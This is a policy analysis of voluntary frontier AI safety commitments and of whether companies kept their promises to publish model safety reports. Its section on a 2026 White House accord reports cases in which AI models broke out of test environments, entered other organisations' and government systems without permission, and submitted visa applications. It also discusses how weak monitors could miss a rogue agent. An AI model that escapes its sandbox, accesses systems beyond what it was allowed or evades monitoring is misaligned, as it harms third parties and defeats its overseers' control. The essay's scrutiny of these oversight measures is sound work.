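In Commitment VI, companies promise to "adhere to" I to V and to give people the responsibility and resources for the work. Without it, a company could satisfy most of the list by publishing a good document and ignoring it. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rated companies on the Seoul commitments, it distinguished frameworks that a company had substantially implemented from those where implementation was still in progress or its extent was unclear. For the top rating, it relied on the companies' own survey answers, which shows that outsiders can see little of this work.

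Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped in 2024 that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Whether they do depends mostly on Commitment VII, on public transparency. It lets companies withhold information if publishing it would add to the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

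The company decides whether this exception applies. The UK government's text provides for no review of that decision and doesn't require the company to say that it is withholding something. The balancing test is a weak safeguard because the company must weigh its own trade secrets against a benefit that goes to everyone else. The wording also leaves unclear whether the test of disproportion applies to both reasons for secrecy or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, any increase in risk, however slight, would justify withholding information.

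The Seoul commitments contain a broader exception to disclosure than the 2023 White House commitments. Under the White House text, companies could withhold details of dangerous-capability evaluations if disclosing them would be irresponsible, but commercial secrecy was not a listed reason. The Seoul text adds that reason and applies it to everything from risk assessments to internal governance. A company could plausibly use the exception to withhold the exact design of its filters, which a rival could copy and an attacker could study. It would have a much weaker case for hiding that a model had reached a threshold.

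Some promises fall outside the exception. The opening promise to publish a safety framework has no exception attached, so a company can leave details out of its framework but can't keep the whole thing secret. The exception doesn't apply to VIII either. Because VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders has to explain that in public, and it can't cite commercial sensitivity as a reason not to.

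Companies "should still share" the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body these appoint. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For most of the signatories this is the United States, and for Naver and Samsung it is South Korea. The United Kingdom keeps the list of signatories but isn't the home government of any of the twenty. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. The British government could still ask for information as a trusted actor, but it has no special claim to receive it.

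### Where the promise to report on models stands

Outside the numbered list, companies "affirm their commitment to implement" best practices that include publicly reporting a model's capabilities, its limits, and the uses for which it is and isn't appropriate.

Critics can point to the word "commitment" and conclude that a company that releases a frontier model without a report has broken a promise. The company can reply that the numbered commitments are the real undertakings, that they concern the safety framework more than individual models, and that the list of practices has no deadline. This disagreement arose in 2025 over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose safety report came late.

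The critics have the stronger argument that the duty exists, since it would be strange for a company to "affirm" a commitment and owe nothing under it. The duty's place outside the numbered list even strengthens it in one respect. The exception in VII covers only the implementation of I to VI, so commercial sensitivity does not excuse a company from reporting a model's limits. The text gives critics less support on timing. Their best argument relies on the word "current". If leading developers normally publish a safety report on the day of release, doing so is arguably the current best practice. This inference is reasonable, but a company can dispute it.

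The best-practice promise covers reporting on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses but, unlike the White House text, doesn't mention safety test results. A critic who argues that a company must report those results under the Seoul text has to rely on commitment VII, which calls for transparency about how the company carried out its risk assessments under commitment I. The exception for secrets does apply to commitment VII. A two-page document that describes what a model does well and where it fails might therefore satisfy the best practice but not commitment VII.

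### Room to change course

The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, and the text doesn't describe a way to withdraw. The companies that signed the White House commitments, by contrast, intended them to last until regulation replaced them.

Companies reserved the right to change their methods. Because the science is still developing, their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", though they promise to announce any change publicly and give their reasons. On a narrow reading, a company may revise its framework, for instance by moving a threshold after better tests become available. The wording also permits a broader reading, in which the paragraphs themselves are just approaches and only the three outcomes are fixed. A company could then drop thresholds entirely once it had announced another way of managing risk.

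The bolder reading would nullify almost all of the document, and the governments are unlikely to have understood the text that way. Under either reading, a company that weakens its framework doesn't automatically breach the commitments, but it does if it fails to explain the change. Outsiders can detect this by comparing successive versions of the framework and looking for the company's reasons, so a breach is easier to prove when a company changes its framework silently than when it openly announces a bad change.

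Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

### The G7 code and its reporting scheme

The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments issued in October 2023, includes many of the same measures. Its eleven actions for organisations that build advanced AI include assessing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on capabilities and limits, and investing in security. The UK government listed the code among the earlier commitments that the Seoul summit built on.

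The main difference is that the code is guidance from governments, and companies did not sign it. Critics can therefore accuse a company of ignoring the code, but they can accuse it of breaking a promise only if it had separately promised to follow the code.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting scheme in February 2025. Participating companies answer a standard set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. If a company describes how it tests models before release, for example, readers can check that description against its safety reports and compare it with a rival's answer to the same question.

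### The New Delhi pledges

The OECD scheme may also be used to track pledges that companies made at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The companies are expected to report their progress through similar channels, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group.

Thirteen developers signed these pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, by Singh and colleagues' count. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. There are two commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces "two significant commitments" but then reads out four, the last three all about testing AI in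 different languages and settings.

Under the first New Delhi commitment, companies will publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, based on anonymised and aggregated data, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Kumar (2026) reports in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that companies can do this directly or through international collaborations. The Asia Group says the deadline is the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027. Under the second commitment, companies will work with governments and local groups on better tests of how AI performs in underrepresented languages and cultures. They can choose their own tools and methods, according to the IANS news agency report *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

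The first pledge adds a duty that outsiders can check, which is to publish usage statistics by the Geneva summit. But the published descriptions set no minimum, so a single chart might count, and a joint publication could make it hard to tell which companies contributed. The second pledge is much harder to assess because it has no baseline or target. A company that had added one benchmark in Tamil could claim to have strengthened its testing, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

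Neither New Delhi pledge deals with the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul text, so a company that keeps both may still be in breach of its Seoul commitments. Singh and colleagues point out that the declaration that states endorsed in New Delhi doesn't contain the word "safety". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of it reached the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports both comments.

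### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026. Governments or groups of companies issued the other texts. The principles came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and further confidential talks that the foundation ran afterwards. There are ten principles, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

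The themes of the Dumfries House Principles on AI include "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, care for the environment, and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. Their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The announcement names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose people contributed.

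Some coverage blurs the difference between contributing to a text and promising to follow it. The headline of Faisal (2026), *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, suggests a deal, but the article reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said that AI developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress", but his statement doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular action.

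The principles therefore add no duty that anyone can check. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, came close to describing what would make them checkable. He said engineers now had to put the principles into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong.

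## What the September 2026 White House accord requires

In the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino describes similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that Google made a similar admission, and that the companies' models had hacked government agencies as well as firms. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives responded by signing an accord of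 fewer than 400 words.

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have written most of the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner, then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Zuckerberg had kept Meta out of the industry's calls for a slowdown, which may help explain why none of the accord's four points limits the pace of development.

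### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Some early coverage suggested that more people had signed. The Associated Press report by Rugaber and colleagues opened with Trump's statement that "a large group of leaders" had signed, and more than thirty people sat at the president's table that day.

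Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch, but the Associated Press, Mascellino's article and several other accounts list the same six signatories. Microsoft's missing signature leaves a gap because the company develops its own models as well as holding stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's signature does not bind Microsoft's models. The commitments that Microsoft and Amazon made in 2023 and at Seoul still apply.

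Nvidia is an odd fit because the accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia, though it also trains models, mainly sells the chips that other developers use. Press accounts of the text mention no definition of a frontier model, so Nvidia could argue that the accord requires little of it. That argument is hard to sustain because in December Nvidia accepted the same deadlines as the other five companies, including the one for hiring an auditor.

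### The four layers

The accord's substance is a list of "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. The company runs "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) during training and deployment. The controls deal with areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
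2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the arrangement, receives reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

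Suppose a company gives a model a hacking exercise inside a sealed test environment, and the model finds a way onto the open internet. The controls should detect this and let staff stop the run. If the alarm took three hours to reach anyone, the internal team should find out why and get the problem fixed. The auditor might later review a sample of such incidents and trigger a few alarms to test them. The board committee should hear from the staff who run the controls, from the internal team and from the auditor, and check that the problem was fixed.

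So every report goes to the board committee. The four layers don't require the committee to pass anything on to the government or the public, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has no part in them. Zuckerberg described the same arrangement after the lunch, saying that the companies' boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

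The accord requires the controls to operate during training as well as deployment, which is its clearest advance on the 2023 commitments. The incidents that prompted the accord happened during testing, so a commitment that applied only from release would not have covered them.

The line about hacking can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a company promises a result, and it breaks the accord whenever one of its models gets into someone's system uninvited. The more natural reading is that the company promises to have controls aimed at that result. An incident then shows that the controls failed, but the company can answer that it had them and that it found and fixed the fault. Outsiders could judge whether the company had kept this promise only by learning what the controls were, which the company has no duty to reveal. The word "unintended" also means that the line does not cover hacking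 a company intends its model to do, such as an authorised test of a client's defences.

### Terms the accord leaves undefined

The accord calls both the auditor and the board committee "independent", but no definition has been reported for either. Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But American law restricts what else a financial auditor may sell to a listed client, and a public body inspects the auditor's work. An AI company could hire a firm that also advises it on security, or one that depends on it for most of its income, and a critic could cite little in the accord's wording against that choice except the word "independent".

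The same problem affects the board committee. A signatory could use the stock exchanges' test for independent directors, which broadly excludes people with a material relationship to the company. But even a director who passes may not be free to challenge management. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and so can replace directors.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designed a monitor to check one in every thousand actions by its AI agents, an auditor could confirm that it checks exactly that share and the company would pass, although a rogue agent would probably escape notice for a long time. Financial auditors distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as designed. The accord clearly requires the second assessment.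 Any argument that it also requires the first has to rely on the word "robust", which describes the controls a company must have but doesn't appear in the auditor's task.

The accord's wording covers the controls around the models, but some press summaries make the audit sound broader. The Straits Times, for example, reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, which would mean examining the models' behaviour.

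The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets the company choose which kind of reviewer to use. An accounting firm would probably inspect records, interview staff and check that procedures had been followed. A research group such as METR would be more likely to attack the monitoring system and see which attacks it missed. Either could satisfy the accord, though their reports would contain very different information.

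The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, as Mascellino notes. Musk joked that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Under the four layers, each company hires its own evaluator, so his description doesn't quite fit them, but it may turn out to fit the meetings.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them in a post on X on 3 December. Stan lists five commitments, three due by the end of December and two by the end of January. The table combines them with the accord's undated promises.

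| Promise | Due | Evidence that the company kept it | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run internal controls during training and deployment | No date | Design documents, monitoring logs, records of alarms and responses | Mostly no, though an outside victim might reveal a failure |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Names, powers, budget and reporting line | Probably the team's existence, less likely its powers |
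| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract that sets out the work | The auditor's name, if either side discloses it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The roadmap | Yes, if "announce" means publishing it |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | A dated document in force at the company | Only if the company chooses to publish it |
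| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | A list of members and the minutes | Perhaps the members, almost certainly not the minutes |
| Obtain an independent assessment of the controls | No date | The auditor's report | No duty to publish it |
| Fix the problems that the teams and auditors identify | No date | A record of each finding and its repair | No duty to publish it |
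| Meet other signatories regularly to set standards | No date | Agreed standards, a schedule of meetings | Only if the companies publish them |

The roadmap is the only item whose wording implies that the public will learn anything. A company might still announce that it has a roadmap and describe it in only two sentences. A useful roadmap would name each control, give a date for it and identify the models it will apply to, so that someone could check the company's progress in June.

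Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no finished standard to test against. Companies also aim to hold the board committee's review of compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired on 31 December is unlikely to have finished by then, and no deadline requires it, so a company could meet every date without having had a single control audited. The committee would probably have to rely on what the company's own staff told it.

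A company that missed the auditor deadline would clearly be in breach, but outsiders might not find out. The accord commits companies to hiring an auditor but doesn't require them to name it, so a journalist may have to rely on a company's statement that it has hired one. Confirmation from the auditor would be better evidence, and a description of what the auditor may inspect would be better still.

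### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal task force that negotiated the deadlines didn't exist when the companies signed. At the time, Trump talked about a board of about ten people to police AI safety and naming someone to oversee the agreement. He announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its name uses the term he has ordered agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence".

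The Force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks as members.

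It is a little surprising that FTC chairman Ferguson was helping to lead the Force five days after the signing. Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI on the day of the signing, he left out the FTC, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

The Force's powers are much less clear. Trump's announcement told it to coordinate the federal government's efforts but did not specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Congress has not given the Force any statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it has no power of its own to fine a company or demand its records, although its members run agencies that have legal powers.

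The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the companies' January deadlines. By then the Force is due to complete a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for them. It also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

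Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Clayton lead a working group on the accord. The group is the closest thing the accord has to an official supervisor. Its officials meet the signatories about what they promised, which never happened with the 2023 signatories. The group could ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, but it has no evident duty to publish the answers.

Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American brokers already belong to a private body that writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the commission that Clayton used to chair. An AI body with similar powers could decide who counts as an independent auditor and what an audit has to test. If it only published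 best practices, it would add little to the regular meetings that the companies have already promised.

### The instruction to report incidents

The Force took its first action in the second week of October, before it had a charter. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the instruction was prompted by an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

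The government gave this instruction to all AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. It isn't part of the accord, and the companies had not promised to follow it. A company that hides an incident has therefore defied the Force but hasn't necessarily broken the accord. It may have broken the accord too if it failed to tell the board committee or failed to fix the fault.

Michael's job is to build a reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system will need a minimum threshold for seriousness, because users constantly try to jailbreak popular chatbots, and reporting every success would make the few cases that matter hard to find. The visa applications are harder to classify than a hack that involves breaking into a system. Anyone can fill in a public form, so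 the model may not have broken into anything, but it was plainly using a government system in a way that nobody intended.

Reports to the government would still help officials judge compliance, even if the public never read them. Officials could compare a company's account of an incident with what the victim told them, and ask the board committee whether the company had given it the same account. Outsiders would benefit only if the Force published some of the results.

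### How people received it

The case for the accord is that it gives safety work a structure that somebody can inspect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, which companies need for safety research as well as for new capabilities. Sacks went further and called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference on the postwar economy. That conference founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whereas the accord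 created no institutions.

Amodei signed the accord but was less enthusiastic about it. He told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". If so, the accord is better understood as an agreement to build a system of checks that does not yet exist.

The accord contains no penalty and no stated way to hold a company liable, so any legal consequences would have to come from other laws. Critics focused on this lack of consequences. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" asked Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, though he added that companies can't simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, none of which the accord provides.

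Barbry's other criticism, that an audit won't stop incidents like those of the summer, seems too strong. An auditor who checked whether a supposedly sealed test environment could reach the internet might well have caught the fault behind Anthropic's four cases. But the auditor would have had to check before the test, and the company would have had to act on the finding. The accord lets the company decide when audits happen.

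Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. In a declaration on 21 September, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had already called for compulsory testing and outside review of the most advanced models. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

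The December dates address part of this criticism. In October the accord had no timetable, so a company could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely without breaking a promise. The roadmaps and minimum standards may also supply some of the missing detail, if they are specific and companies make them public. The objection about penalties still applies.

### No promise to publish a safety report

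The 2023 signatories committed to publish a report for every significant new public release covered by the scope clause. The detailed press accounts of the 2026 accord include no comparable commitment. The accord's four layers produce many documents, but these go only to people inside each company or to the auditor it hired.

A company that had all four layers in place but published nothing would have a good case that it had kept the accord. The opening lines could be read as implying a duty to publish, because the signatories declare there that every company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and it is fair to ask how a secret audit could build public trust. But that sentence describes what the signatories believe, and the specific undertakings come after it.

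The two sets of promises also cover different things. A safety report describes a particular model, whereas the accord's audit examines the company's controls, which may cover dozens of models, many of them unreleased. A company could have excellent controls but publish nothing about its newest model, or publish detailed test results while its monitoring system missed much of what its agents did. The accord's reported terms also omit several subjects from the 2023 promises, including rewards for outsiders who find flaws, watermarks, and research on bias.

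The accord doesn't cancel any of the earlier promises. The 2023 promise to publish reports still stands for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and so do the reporting practices that xAI affirmed at Seoul. Anyone who complains in 2027 that one of the six released a model without a safety report will have to cite one of the older texts and show that it covers the release.

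## Deciding whether a release needs a safety report

Anyone who cites one of the older commitments against a new release has to take four steps:

1. Check that the company signed a text that promises reports on its models.
2. Find the scope clause that the company accepted.
3. Compare the model with the baseline in that clause.
4. Decide whether the company made the model available in a way that counts as a public release.

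Checking whether the company signed a text before examining the model saves work, because a company can't breach a text it never signed. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. It had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so the complaint about the missing report has to rest on the Seoul text.

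xAI could hardly deny that Grok 4 met the Seoul definition of a frontier model. Musk told the launch audience that it was "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) claims "new state-of-the-art performance" on difficult benchmarks. The company didn't answer when Fortune asked whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, replied to critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. A safety researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Hendrycks's reply doesn't meet that objection, since a company can't keep a promise to report by testing in private.

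### How the two 2023 clauses diverge

Suppose a single score could measure a model's overall capability. The leading company's best model scores 90 and the runner-up's scores 85. A third company, whose previous best scored 70, launches a model that scores 80. If the industry frontier means the best models on launch day, the new model falls outside the July 2023 clause. The September clause still covers it because it scores higher than the company's previous best.

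Suppose the runner-up signed in July and launches a model that scores 88. The company doesn't have to produce a report because the model still trails the leader, but a company that signed in September has to produce one for a model that scores 80.

Meta came close to this situation with Muse Spark, which it launched on 8 April 2026. Fortune (2026), relying on Meta's own benchmark results, reported that the model was competitive with its leading rivals on many tasks but didn't surpass them across the board. It was a clear recovery from Llama 4, Meta's poorly received model of April 2025. Meta signed in July 2023, so if the baseline moves with the field, it probably didn't have to publish a report, though it published one of more than 150 pages. Nvidia signed the September version and would have had to publish a report for an identical model if it was Nvidia's best yet.

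The third step is harder than the example suggests because real models don't have a single score. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now does business, reports mixed results against Anthropic's Fable 5. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, Grok 4.5 completed 29% of the tasks and Fable 5 completed 24%. On DeepSWE 1.1, which tests the repair of existing software, Grok 4.5 scored 53% and Fable 5 scored 70%. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* judged that Grok 4.5 was not generally as capable as the leading models. That seems fair, but a company could pick whichever benchmark suited its case.

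A company's own launch claims are often the best evidence, because the company can't easily disown them. If it advertises a model as the world's most capable, it can't credibly argue soon afterwards that the model was behind the frontier. Musk claimed less for Grok 4.5, calling it "an Opus-class model", after a line of Anthropic models, in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was claiming that it matched a rival's models, which could satisfy the Seoul definition but not the July clause.

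### Is the baseline fixed or moving?

Most of the hard cases depend on whether the July clause's baseline stays at the models of July 2023 or changes as newer models are released.

Like the named models, the introduction to the White House text supports the fixed reading. It describes the commitments as ones that companies "are making today", so the clause's phrase "any currently released models" naturally refers to the same day. The reporting commitment's purpose also favours this reading, because users of the third-best model need to know its limits as much as users of the best one do.

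Other evidence suggests that the baseline changes over time. The named models follow "e.g.", so they are examples, and a drafter who wanted a permanent baseline could have written "more powerful than GPT-4". Companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation arrived, which could take years and leave a fixed baseline badly out of date. The September clause names no models, and its phrase "current most advanced model produced by the company" is easier to read as a comparison that the company makes again with each release.

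By late 2026, a baseline fixed at GPT-4 covers even many cheap models, so only the word "significant" excludes minor releases. A baseline that moves with the most capable model covers only releases that surpass it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July 2026, scored 45.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while Fable 5 scored 46.8%. If that test decided the matter, a gap of 1.3 percentage points would exempt OpenAI from reporting on its flagship model.

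The fixed reading is better, mainly because the moving one frees a company from reporting as soon as it falls slightly behind. But the wording is loose enough that a company could rely on the moving reading in good faith. Critics therefore have their strongest case when both readings cover a release, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google promoted as the leader on common benchmarks.

On either reading, the clause compares a new model only with "released" models, so a company can't avoid a report by pointing to a stronger model that only its own staff can use.

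### Disputed releases and their delays

The delay runs from the day the public could first use a model to the date on its report. Either date can be uncertain. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after launch, but an earlier version may have existed. Nolan found no report on 17 July, so the delay was between 8 and 42 days.

| Release | Released | Report dated | Delay in days | Company's explanation | Objection |
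|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Exact number unclear | None reported | The company had promised timely reports |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | April 2025 | No significant delay reported | None reported | The report was short and thin |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No full report; some scores on 14 May 2025 | About 30 to the scores | "Not a frontier model" | It was more capable than GPT-4o |
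| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 at most | An adviser said that xAI had run tests | Nobody outside could see the results |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | About 19 February 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | Tests of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied | The update seemed to run on a new model |
| Meta Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 | Meta had tested the model before release | Meta could have published those results at launch |
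| Meta Muse Spark Contemplating | From April 2026, gradually | 3 June 2026 | 56 at most | None reported | The mode improved on sensitive biology and chemistry tasks |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | None reported | The report should have accompanied the launch |

A short delay in publishing a report can still matter if a model spreads quickly, but a delay isn't automatically a breach, since the 2023 text sets no deadline. Muse Spark is a mild case. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests from before the launch, which found that the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological capabilities before the company added safeguards. Meta had this information when it decided to launch, but users didn't get it until 20 days later.

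The dispute over Llama 4 was about the content of Meta's report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that critics had faulted it for its lack of length and detail. It was about as long as Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Whether Meta owed a full report depends on the baseline used in the scope test. If the baseline was fixed at GPT-4, Meta owed one, and critics could measure what it published against the list in the commitment. If the baseline had moved, Meta could answer that Llama 4 trailed its rivals and that even a report of about six pages was more than it had promised.

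### Previews and limited access

The 2023 reporting commitment applies to "public releases" and makes no exception for previews. A release can reasonably be treated as public if people can get access without the company selecting them, even if they have to pay or accept a warning that the model is experimental.

Under this test, OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 wasn't a public release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its capabilities. On this reading, the company didn't have to publish a safety report until the general launch about two weeks later.

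Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview too, but it was open to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, published a report when it released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview". The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes safety evaluations carried out before deployment. OpenAI's practice doesn't bind other companies, but it weakens the argument that the industry regards previews as exempt.

Companies can also release a model in stages. Grok 4.5 first reached developers, users of the coding tool Cursor on every plan, and people with its add-ins for Microsoft Office. SpaceXAI planned to add it to its consumer apps later. A company might want to count the consumer launch as the real release, but by then a great many strangers would already be using the model. The Midas Project didn't wait for that launch before complaining that Grok 4.5 had come out without a report. (It argued that the omission may also have broken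 California law.)

### Products and modes built on an existing model

If a company puts a year-old model into a new app for accountants, the app needs no report, because the 2023 promise covers new "model" releases. The app may need one if it gives the model tools or extra computing time that let it do things it couldn't do before. The heading of the reporting commitment refers to "model or system capabilities", and the red-teaming commitment includes the effects of tool use. This wording supports a duty to report on a system whose abilities go well beyond those in the model's existing report.

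OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, belongs in this second group. OpenAI released it in early 2025 and published a system card weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. By publishing a card, OpenAI treated the tool as needing one, so it could not easily have claimed afterward that Deep Research was only a product, and the remaining dispute was over the timing.

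Google took the opposite position in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher gives this account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project.

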